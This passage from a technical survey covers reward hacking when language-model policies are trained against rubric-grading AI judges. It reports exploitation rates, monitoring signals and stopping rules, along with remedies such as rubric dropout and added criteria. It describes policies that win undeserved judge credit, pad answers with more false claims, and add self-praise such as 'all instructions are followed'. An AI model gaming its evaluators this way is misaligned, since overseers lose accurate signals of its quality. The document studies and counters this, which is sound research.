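Each run also had only one planted bias, which always added the same bonus. A real judge may have several overlapping biases, and a policy might exploit each a little without any single phrase or habit becoming common enough to notice. The main experiments used only one policy, with 4 billion parameters. A larger policy might adopt the three-part format more easily and much sooner, so the onset steps are specific to this model, and developers can't use them to decide when to start checking their own runs.

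## Training runs scored by independent judges

Wang, Hao and colleagues could measure exploitation in CHERRL because they had planted the flaw themselves. In an ordinary run nobody knows the true score, so developers need another judge to score each checkpoint. Two studies from 2026 used stronger language models that supplied no reward. In both, a weak training judge's score kept rising after the stronger models' scores had leveled off or started to fall.

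### Two training judges and a panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained four policies from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each domain, GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward for one policy, and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model, supplied it for the other. The held-out evaluator was a panel of three models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

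The researchers first had both judges grade the untrained model's responses and compared their verdicts with the panel's majority vote.

| Training judge | Domain | Same verdict as panel | Met, but panel says unmet | Unmet, but panel says met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
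| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

An agreement rate of 83 percent may not be good enough for training, because it was measured on responses that had not been optimized against the reward. The error rate can grow as the policy learns which responses earn undeserved credit.

### The exploitation rate

To track this growth, Mahmoud and colleagues graded each policy's responses to the same 300 test prompts every 25 training steps. They call a criterion newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but marked it as unmet at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that the panel rejects:

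exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

The sums run over all criteria for all prompts. w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if all three panel models mark it unmet and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a checkpoint has ten newly credited criteria, five with weight 3 and five with weight 1, for a total weight of 20. All three panel models reject three of the heavier criteria and one of the lighter ones. These weigh 10 together, so the exploitation rate is 10/20, or 50 percent. If only two of the models reject a fourth heavier criterion, that criterion doesn't count. A majority rule would count it and give 65 percent, so requiring all three models to agree gives a lower estimate.

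| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rises from 39% to 65% | Rises from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, the panel rejected about two-thirds of the credit the policy had newly gained. With larger policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rejection rate again started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

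The rate is a share of new credits, so it can also rise when learning slows down. Suppose every checkpoint brings five undeserved credits by chance, perhaps because the policy words some answers differently. If there are also ten real improvements early in training but only three later, the rate rises from 5/15, or 33 percent, to 5/8, or 63 percent. A criterion that the policy loses at one checkpoint and regains at the next also counts as new, so there are always some new credits to count.

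Slower learning probably explains part of the rise under the weak judge, but not all of it. The researchers report that training produced a higher number of undeserved credits as well as a higher share. Developers who use this measure should log the number of undeserved credits alongside the rate.

The researchers also scored the medical policies on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200, then slipped to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 at step 350 and was still at 31.6 at step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues say the weak-judge policy lost 25 percent of its earlier gain, but the loss is 19 percent by the scores they list. That policy still remained much better than the untrained model. The check is only partly independent because the grader,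 GPT-4.1, comes from OpenAI, as do both training judges.

### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs and had GPT-5.4 describe what went wrong in each. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size. The examples below are invented.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Giving full credit for part of a criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and a daily maximum, and the response gives only the dose. |
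| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why antibiotics won't help, and the response only advises against them. |
| Matching the topic instead of the exact claim | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a warning about one drug interaction, and the response warns about interactions in general. |

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both domains and throughout training. The researchers suspect that grading against a rubric has these weaknesses whichever model does it. They may be right, but the same model described every error, and the way it described them could have made the judges look more alike than they were.

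The grading instructions already told the judges to mark a criterion as met only if the response met every part of it. Developers could also split each compound criterion into separate ones and divide its weight among them. This would make the component curves more informative, too, since a single curve for "dose and daily maximum" can't show which half the policy leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test splitting criteria, and it wouldn't help with the other two kinds of error.

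### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Grading every checkpoint with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no judge. They call it the self-internalization gap and calculate it as follows:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and have it write ten responses to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate the average log probability per token that the policy gives each response with the rubric still in its instructions.
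3. Remove the rubric and calculate the average again for the same response.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from the result of step 3, and average over all the responses.

If a response averages −0.6 per token with the rubric and −0.9 without it, its gap is −0.3. On average, the gap can't be above zero, and its size estimates the per-token KL divergence between the policy with the rubric and the policy without it. A gap closer to zero means that the policy's responses to the question alone are more like its responses when the rubric is included.

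This is a useful target because the policy writes much better answers when it can read the rubric. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel scored responses written with the rubric between 0.75 and 0.83, while the same policy never scored above 0.38 without it. The responses written with the rubric also stayed good throughout training, so a decline in their quality could not have closed the gap.

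In each of the four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will be strongly correlated, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, whereas the training judge's score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint. In the medical runs with the weak judge, at three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the best gap lost at most 0.13 percentage points of panel score, while choosing by the training judge's score lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points. The gap was therefore the better guide, although stopping late lowered the panel score only slightly in these runs.

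The gap can be measured without a judge but not without the rubric, so it can't reveal a decline in anything the rubric leaves out. Even with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found such declines when they asked the panel to compare responses without a rubric.

### When two judges' curves separate

The two-judge comparison in *Rubric Dropout* uses the same weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and rubrics from the same collection, but a different policy family. The held-out judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, costs about 20 times as much per token, so it grades only every 20 steps. The test questions come from HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA.

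In the medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the scores from the training judge and the held-out judge both rose at first. The held-out score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72 percent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the held-out score fell much further, from 67.5 percent to about 46 percent by step 600.

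The two studies support each other, but they aren't fully independent. Researchers at Scale AI led both, and one of them worked on both papers.

Separating curves alone don't prove exploitation, because a judge's bias toward or against long answers can also separate them. A fixed bias can't, since it adds the same amount at every checkpoint. Suppose the training judge adds a point for every 100 words and the held-out judge subtracts one. If responses grow from 200 to 1,000 words while quality stays at 50, the training judge's score rises from 52 to 60 and the held-out judge's falls from 48 to 40.

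A judge can also have a fixed error rate instead of adding a fixed amount. If the true share of met criteria is q, and the judge wrongly accepts a share f of the unmet criteria and wrongly rejects a share m of the met ones, its score is

f + (1 − f − m)q.

With f = 0.4 and m = 0, a fall in q from 0.50 to 0.40 lowers this judge's score from 0.70 to 0.64. The gap between the score and the true share grows from 0.20 to 0.24, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed. But both curves still fall. A fixed error rate can't explain one curve rising while the other falls, as in the medical run, unless the rate differs between criteria. In that case, the policy may be neglecting the criteria that the judge too easily accepts as met, which is also a form of exploitation.

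The researchers acknowledge that their held-out judge's errors could depend on the policy, and they look for other evidence. At step 600 of the science run, the training judge accepted and the held-out judge rejected 43.4 percent of all criteria, while the reverse happened for only 0.1 percent. But an overly strict held-out judge would produce the same pattern. The responses themselves are more convincing, because a reader can see the problem without trusting either judge. Late in the run, every response reached the length limit, and the responses consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

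### Removing criteria at random

The paper's remedy is to remove random criteria at each step. In the main runs, it drops about 30 or 50 percent of them and always keeps at least three. Rewards for all responses in a group use the same criteria, so they remain comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in a single call, so developers can log every component without extra calls.

Suppose one response leads its group by 4 points by meeting one criterion that the others miss. Another leads its group by 4 points by meeting four such criteria, worth one point each. If each criterion has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, both responses lead by 2 points on average. But the first one's lead is always either 4 or 0, while the second's is between 1 and 3 about 88 percent of the time. Shortcuts that satisfy one heavily weighted criterion therefore get a noisier reward than broad improvements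 do. The researchers offer this only as intuition, since the noise leaves the two average leads equal.

The table shows the held-out judge's average score over steps 400 to 600, in percent.

| Policy size | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
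| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout barely changed the peak scores, but it slowed the decline that followed. In the science run with the largest policy, the held-out score fell 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 points with 50 percent dropout.

The medical results are weak evidence because nearly every entry in the table comes from a single training run. The researchers trained only the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50 percent dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2, while the other averaged 23.1, which is about the same as the score without dropout. Chance differences between runs can therefore be as large as the biggest medical gain. The science gains are more credible because they are larger and appear at every policy size and both dropout rates.

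The same doubt applies to the version that drops similar criteria as a group. It beat ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point lead comes from the second pair of runs with the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, but in the first pair, ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points.

Breaking the scores down by type of criterion shows where the policies trained with and without dropout differed. These are the shares of criteria that the held-out judge accepted at step 600 for the 8-billion-parameter policies:

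| Type of criterion | No dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Medical: clinical content | 50.2% | 54.1% |
| Medical: awareness of context (part of clinical content) | 31.3% | 44.0% |
| Medical: communication | 35.4% | 35.9% |
| Science: comparisons | 41.9% | 55.9% |
| Science: limitations | 52.4% | 64.8% |
| Science: impact | 48.9% | 58.0% |
| Science: examples | 59.5% | 63.4% |

Dropout helped most with criteria that call for analysis or attention to the user's situation, and least with communication and examples. The researchers say these demanding criteria are also the first to get worse when a policy exploits its judge. The table can't show this because it compares finished runs instead of following one run over time. The large difference in context awareness also disappeared with the 4-billion-parameter policy, which scored 34.0 percent without dropout and 34.5 percent with it.

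The training judge's verdicts on the same responses would not have helped choose between these policies. In science, it accepted 89.5 percent of all criteria without dropout and 88.3 percent with dropout, slightly favoring the worse policy. The held-out judge accepted 46.0 and 53.4 percent, respectively. By this stage the reward on the training prompts was also close to its maximum in every run, so component curves based on the training judge could rise little further.

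The researchers also tried POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ, because a criterion that every response meets provides no training signal. The medical policy trained this way had an average held-out score of 27.0 percent, compared with 28.2 percent for ordinary training, and the training judge accepted slightly more criteria that the held-out judge rejected. This may be because a policy partway through learning a shortcut uses it in some responses and not others. Scores on the exploited criterion then vary a lot within each group, so POW3R gives that criterion more weight.

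That explanation is plausible, but a 1.2-point difference from a single run isn't enough to establish it, given how much the repeated dropout runs differed. The researchers also recalculated the weights from scratch at every step, whereas the original method smooths them over time.

### Unusual responses inside a reward model

Some monitors look at how a reward model represents responses instead of the scores it gives them. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into a short list of numbers before scoring it. Training favors numbers that predict people's preferences and penalizes any other information they carry about the text.

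The researchers then measured how far the policy's responses had moved from those of the starting model. If s is a response's list of numbers, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix for the starting model's responses, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

This measures distance relative to the usual spread in each direction. Suppose two uncorrelated numbers have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response that differs from the mean by 1 on only the first number has a d² of 1, which is ordinary, but a response that differs by 1 on only the second has a d² of 100. If the starting model's responses follow a normal distribution, only 1 percent have a d² above 9.21. Miao and colleagues flag policy responses beyond the equivalent cutoff for their longer lists, and plot the share of flagged responses during training.

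When ordinary reward models supplied the reward, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. GPT-4 separately labeled responses as exploitative if they were overly cautious, off topic, or wordy and repetitive. Those responses were consistently far from the starting model's, while the other responses stayed close. This pattern held across four language models and 15 datasets.

The method detects unfamiliar responses, though, which aren't always bad. It might flag a policy that learned a much better way to answer and miss one that exploited the reward with ordinary-looking text. The agreement with GPT-4 also covers only the kinds of exploitation GPT-4 was told to look for. Developers can't simply apply the method to an existing reward model, because unusual responses didn't reliably correspond to exploitative ones in an ordinary reward model.

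Miao and colleagues also used the distance as a penalty during training. This improved the policies according to GPT-4's comparisons, but training then reduced the distance directly. A low share of flagged responses is therefore partly a result of the penalty, and is much weaker evidence that exploitation has stopped.

### Stopping rules

A developer with a held-out score still has to decide when a decline is real. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose stopping a run after two consecutive falls in its held-out score and keeping the best checkpoint. They designed the rule for companies that train many customers' models on shared hardware, where stopping a failing run frees the processors for someone else.

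The stopping rule was tested only in simulation. In 60 percent of the simulated preference-training runs, the held-out score rose, peaked and fell. In the rest, it kept rising until the end, apart from random noise. Of the runs that the rule stopped, 98.3 percent were truly in decline, and it stopped 99.3 percent of the declining runs. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.12, on a scale where declines ranged from 0.10 to 0.30, these figures fell to 81.1 and 69.6 percent.

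Such good results depend on the simulated runs clearly rising or clearly falling. The simulation had no healthy runs that leveled off for long, but real runs may do so. If true quality is constant and each score has independent noise, the chance of two consecutive falls somewhere in ten evaluations is about 77 percent. Stopping such a run would do little harm if quality has really stopped improving, but the stop wouldn't be evidence of exploitation.

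Mahmoud and colleagues published scores that allow a small test of the rule on real runs. Using the HealthBench scores, recorded every 50 steps, the rule would have stopped the medical run with the weak judge at step 300 and kept the checkpoint from step 200, which was the best. It wouldn't have stopped the run with the strong judge. But the panel's scores for the weak-judge run fell, rose, then fell twice after step 250, so using those scores the rule wouldn't have stopped that run until step 450. The rule's success therefore depends heavily on which held-out score a developer uses.

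### Evaluators that make the same mistakes

Earlier research on reward models had found that adding more scorers helps less than one might expect. Coste and colleagues (2023) scored each response with an ensemble of reward models and used the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because all the members sometimes made similar errors. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when the members differed only in the final stage of training.

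If k scorers have errors with the same variance σ², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

If five scorers make independent errors, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to 20 percent of a single scorer's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance falls only to 68 percent, and adding more scorers can't bring it below 60 percent. Training can increase the shared error, because the policy can learn to write responses that the scorers misjudge in the same way.

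The same concern applies to panels of judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights met and unmet criteria equally. Each of the three models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. Requiring all three to reject a criterion gave 80.5 in medicine and 80.3 in science, no better than a typical member. In a separate comparison, each model agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97 percent of criteria. The two comparisons used different measures and responses, but together they suggest that the models disagree with the experts on many of the same criteria.

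GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, scored 80.2 and 80.1 against the same experts, so it matched them about as well as the panel did. The panel rejected 15 to 28 percent of the new credit in the strong-judge runs, but experts might sometimes have agreed with the training judge instead. The results for the weak judge are more reliable, because it agreed with the experts less often, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and because its exploitation rate rose during training.

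### Choosing a checkpoint

Developers who use a held-out score to choose a checkpoint have begun to optimize that score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest of the ten scores will then be about 1.5 points too high on average. This also exaggerates any later decline, because later scores are compared with a peak that is too high. The exaggeration matters little for the drop of more than 20 points in the science run of *Rubric Dropout*, but it could account for part of the 3-point difference between the medical peak and the later average.

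The problem grows if researchers also use the same evaluator to make other decisions. *Rubric Dropout* compares five dropout rates on the medical prompts and finds that 50 percent works best, with an average score of 30.1 percent against 27.7 to 29.2 percent for the others. Some of that lead may be luck, since the researchers chose that rate using the same scores they report.

Developers can remove the effect of luck by choosing a checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another, but this doesn't remove the evaluator's biases. An evaluator that scores long answers too highly will tend to pick a checkpoint that writes them, and will score that checkpoint too highly on the new prompts as well. Developers therefore need a different evaluator to grade the chosen checkpoint, preferably a group of people with relevant expertise who played no part in the choice.

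## Quality lost on dimensions that no component scores

A stronger judge can correct wrong verdicts on a rubric's criteria, but it can't grade a criterion that nobody wrote. Wang and colleagues, who built CHERRL, model a judge's score as

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise.

Even a judge that applied a rubric perfectly would miss whatever people value in a response that the rubric doesn't mention. A policy can therefore meet more of the criteria, with every judge agreeing that it does, and still write worse responses.

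### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the second half of their study. The same panel of three leading models compared the starting model's responses to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge, both with and without the rubric. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

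Without the rubric, the judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

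All three judges gave the trained policy a lower overall rating, by between 0.74 and 1.39 points.

These judges had no rubric for individual prompts, but their instructions told them to look for the faults that the researchers suspected. The researchers told them to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also made conciseness one of the five qualities. The faults may well be real, but judges with looser instructions might have preferred the starting model less often.

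The overall rating fell in all four of the study's main runs. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak training judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The strong judge therefore prevented more than half of the loss in medicine and about four-fifths in science. Even in the science run with the strong judge, the trained policy won only 37.6 percent of the overall comparisons with its starting model.

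### What the rubrics reward

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics focus too much on what a response should include and too little on what it should avoid. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. Presence criteria, which reward a response for containing something, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while absence criteria, which penalize errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6 percent. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer could be misleading, padded or off topic.

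| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met by starting model | Met by trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| No incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
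| No forbidden content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence criteria** | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

If an engineer had plotted these seven types as component curves, six would have risen. The exception, forbidden content, carried only 5 percent of the weight. The curve for safety disclaimers, which would have tracked how often the policy told people to see a doctor, would have more than doubled. But the judges without a rubric rated the trained policy's responses slightly less safe, so "safety" would have been a misleading label for that curve.

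Scores on the criteria against incorrect statements also rose slightly, while the rating for factual correctness fell. Both results can be right, because a policy still meets a criterion against one error when it makes a different error.

### Longer answers and more false claims

During the same run, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The responses made more factual claims, and more of those claims were false. To connect these changes with the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared responses to the same prompt across eight checkpoints, because pooling the prompts would have hidden the connection.

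| Correlation with | Presence criteria met | Absence criteria met |
|---|---|---|
| Response length | +0.53 | −0.01 |
| Number of claims | +0.44 | 0.00 |
| Number of incorrect claims | +0.20 | −0.08 |
| Share of claims that are incorrect | −0.01 | −0.12 |

As the policy met more presence criteria, it made more false claims, but the last row shows that the share of its claims that were false didn't rise. The decline in factual correctness therefore doesn't mean that its claims became less reliable. The judges' scale gives a 5 for one or two errors and a 1 for five or more, so a longer answer can score lower at the same error rate. If 10 percent of claims are false, an answer with 20 claims has two errors and scores 5, while one with 50 claims has five errors and scores 1.

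The loss matters because a patient who reads the whole answer still encounters more false statements. A developer who logged only the share of correct claims could have seen a flat curve, but also logging the number of false claims per response would show the increase.

The evidence for the proposed cause is correlational. The researchers did not retrain the policy on a more balanced rubric to see whether the decline went away, though they list this as a next step. They also trained each policy only once, and they used language models both to judge the responses and to sort the criteria.

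The researchers repeated the comparison on prompts from HealthBench, whose rubrics put 22.5 percent of their weight on absence criteria. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points and factual correctness by 0.42. The researchers say the weaker effects are consistent with the more balanced rubrics, but the policy never trained on those rubrics and the judges who gave these ratings didn't use them, so their balance can't explain the smaller declines. A more likely reason is that responses to these prompts grew less, from 2,067 to 3,444 characters.

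A second rubric is also limited as an outside check, because two rubrics can leave out the same things even if different people write them. This policy's HealthBench score rose by about 10 points during training, but on prompts from the same benchmark, the judges without a rubric rated its responses slightly worse overall than the starting model's. The gap between judges in *Rubric Dropout* can similarly miss losses in quality that the criteria don't cover, because both judges grade the same criteria.

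### Length growth and other cases

Policies drifted toward longer answers even before rubrics became a common source of reward. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama policies on three preference datasets, each with a single learned reward. On WebGPT, a dataset of questions that need long answers, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

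The researchers grouped responses into bands of 20 tokens and measured the increase in reward within each band to see how much of the total increase came from length. The within-band increase was only 2 percent of the total on WebGPT, compared with 27 percent on a dialogue dataset and 53 percent on technical questions. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. It was 15 percent with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together.

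They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. In comparisons judged by language models, the resulting WebGPT policy beat the starting model 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for the policy trained on the learned reward. Length alone can't explain the 56 percent, because picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave longer responses (141 tokens on average, compared with 118) but a win rate of only 48 percent. Training on length must have changed other qualities that the formula didn't reward.

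Human-written rubrics didn't solve the problem. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) used them to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy, then tested it on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares a policy's answers with those of a reference model. Training raised the win rate from 30.0 to 46.4 percent, but after AlpacaEval's statistical correction for length, the rate went from 28.2 to 28.0 percent. The correction may remove some real improvement if the longer answers were also more useful, but it leaves no sign of a gain apart from length. This evidence isn't fully independent of the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, because several researchers worked on both.

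Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model that searches for sources and writes long research answers. When they used one general set of grading instructions for all questions, 500 training steps raised the score on a test of scientific literature reviews from 73.4 to 80.6, but scores on three other tests fell by 1.5 to 3.6 points. All the training questions in this comparison came from a scientific dataset, which may have contributed to the losses. The grading criteria also mattered, since only one of those three scores fell noticeably when the same questions were used with separate rubrics based on search results.

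There is less direct evidence that sycophancy grows under multi-attribute rewards. The theory of Shapira and colleagues applies to any total reward, including a sum of component scores, but their experiments used reward models that give one overall score. The best-known case from a deployed model, a 2025 update to GPT-4o, wasn't a controlled experiment.

### Penalizing a known fault

Once developers notice a fault, they can write a criterion against it. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdvancedIF* while training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. Early on, the policy began to add statements such as "all instructions are followed," and the judge gave it undeserved credit. The researchers added two criteria to every prompt, one requiring a clean response without oddities such as long self-evaluations and the other requiring that the last sentence not be cut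 off.

Their reward made these criteria unusually powerful. A response earned 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a single line of self-praise could reduce its reward from 1 to 0. If the reward had been the share of criteria met, failing one criterion out of ten would have lowered it by only 0.1.

He et al. report that the two criteria solved the problem, and that without them the policy tended to write such statements or overlong responses. They support this with examples, not counts. The policy's score on their own benchmark rose from 51.4 to 58.1 percent, but that gain came from the whole method, which also included a judge trained on experts' verdicts. The benchmark's prompts were designed to avoid testing factual knowledge, so the score can't show whether accuracy fell.

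Self-praise is also easy to penalize because it is visible in the text. The judge can penalize a false medical claim only if it can identify the claim as false. A criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" therefore catches only the factual errors that the judge can identify, even though its wording covers all of them.

### Writing criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues wanted to catch faults without waiting for a developer to notice them. At each training step, their method adds to the human-written rubric for each prompt:

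1. The current policy and a comparison model each write eight responses. The comparison model is either the starting model or the policy from the previous step.
2. A language model compares the responses in pairs and lists meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns these differences into new criteria with weights.
4. It merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.

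The table shows the AlpacaEval results for several rewards. The fixed general criteria are the same for every prompt.

| Reward | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| A judge's overall rating | 42.2% | 26.9% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written rubrics and fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Human-written rubrics and new criteria, compared with starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
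| Human-written rubrics and new criteria, compared with previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The new criteria added about 8 points to the ordinary win rate but only 2.4 to 3.5 points to the corrected one. This widening gap suggests that the policy was still gaining from length, even though some of the new criteria discouraged excessive lists and detail. After the correction, the fixed general criteria did almost as well as the new ones.

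Rezaei and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for adding criteria. They suppose that true quality is a weighted sum of many pass-or-fail criteria, of which the rubric lists only some. The difference between the training update the policy gets and the one it would get from the complete list is then at most

G × (total weight of the missing criteria),

where G measures how strongly the policy's log probabilities respond to changes in its internal weights. Adding a missing criterion lowers this limit, but it can still increase the actual error. Suppose the rubric leaves out depth and brevity, each with weight 1, and every response has exactly one of the two. Together they add 1 point to every response, so leaving both out doesn't affect the update. If the developers add only depth, the limit is cut in half, but the reward now favors long answers and the error rises from zero. Rezaei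 and colleagues themselves describe the method as a step toward the complete list, not a way to recover it.

In DR Tulu, a language model reads all the responses to a prompt at each step and writes positive criteria for useful new findings and negative ones for bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make citations look precise. The training program drops any added criterion on which every response gets the same score, then keeps the ones whose scores vary most. The original criteria from the first search stay throughout.

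Without the evolving criteria, the average score on three tests was up to 2 points lower, and the difference grew during training. This is evidence that the criteria helped overall, but it doesn't show how much they reduced copying or any other specific fault. Shao and colleagues also found that higher training reward didn't necessarily mean higher test scores.

The rule for dropping criteria makes training harder to monitor. If the policy stops copying, every response gets the same score on the criterion against copying, so the program drops that criterion and its curve ends. The same thing happens if every response copies. GRPO would have ignored the criterion at that step anyway, but dropping it also means the developers lose their record of the fault. They could keep that record by grading a sample of responses on the dropped criteria without including the results in the reward. The developers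 also can't compare total reward between distant steps, because the criteria used to calculate it have changed.

Comparing a policy's responses only with one another can also miss a fault they all share. The language model is more likely to detect gradual changes when it compares the policy's responses with the starting model's, as in one version of Rezaei and colleagues' method.

### The next omission

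Adding a criterion changes the total reward, and therefore how the total covaries with every attribute that still has no score. In the earlier example with four responses, the most complete response was inaccurate, so training lowered accuracy. Suppose the developers notice and add accuracy to the reward with weight 3. Suppose also that only the most and least complete responses use plain language, which nobody scores.

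| Attribute | Before training | Original reward, β = 1 | Accuracy added, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 1.50 | 2.49 | 1.69 |
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Plain language (not scored) | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

With the accuracy score added, accuracy rises to 0.92, but plain language becomes rare because the responses that are both accurate and fairly complete are full of jargon. Plain language had become more common under the original reward, so a developer who checked it before adding the accuracy score would have found nothing wrong. Each change to the reward therefore calls for another check of the attributes outside it.

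No fixed list of criteria can rule out such losses in general. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) prove in *CARMO* that for any finite set of criteria, some possible true reward is uncorrelated with all of them, though people's actual preferences may be far less extreme. They propose writing new criteria for each prompt, which makes the list more relevant but still leaves it finite.

### What an overall rating can find

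A judge's overall rating can reflect anything the judge notices, including faults that nobody has listed. It can therefore reveal a loss that no component curve shows, but not which quality declined. A one-point fall might come from padding, false claims, poor organization or any combination of these. Mahmoud and colleagues could identify conciseness as the largest decline only because they had asked for a separate rating of it. If the policy had also become condescending, only the overall rating could have reflected that.

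An overall rating can also stay steady while large changes offset each other. On the HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by 0.24 points while completeness rose by 0.84 and conciseness fell by 1.38. A judge that gave slightly more weight to completeness might have reported no decline.

Developers lose much of the benefit of an overall rating if they add it to the reward, because the policy then trains against it too. When Rezaei and colleagues used a judge's overall rating as the only reward, the trained model's length-corrected win rate ended below the starting model's.

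An overall rating is more useful when developers keep it out of the reward and use it to find responses to read. Mahmoud and colleagues had 432 prompts on which most of the panel picked a winner both with and without the rubric. On 304 of them, most of the panel chose the trained policy when using the rubric but the starting model when giving an overall rating. Developers can read a sample of such pairs to identify what got worse, then score that quality at earlier checkpoints to find out when the decline began.

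## Pareto fronts for comparing checkpoints and methods

When developers score checkpoints on several attributes, usually no checkpoint is best on all of them. A Pareto front narrows the choice of checkpoint without requiring developers to decide how much safety to trade for helpfulness. Researchers also use Pareto fronts to compare training methods, often by reducing each front to a single number. Both uses can mislead if the attribute scores are wrong.

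### Dominance and hypervolume

One option dominates another if it scores at least as high on every attribute and higher on at least one. The Pareto front contains the options that no other option dominates.

Suppose method X produces three policies, with helpfulness and safety scores of (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). Method Y produces one policy, at (2.5, 2.3). None of X's policies dominates another, so all three are on X's front. Y's policy dominates X's (2, 2) policy but neither of the other two, so dominance alone isn't enough to determine which method is better.

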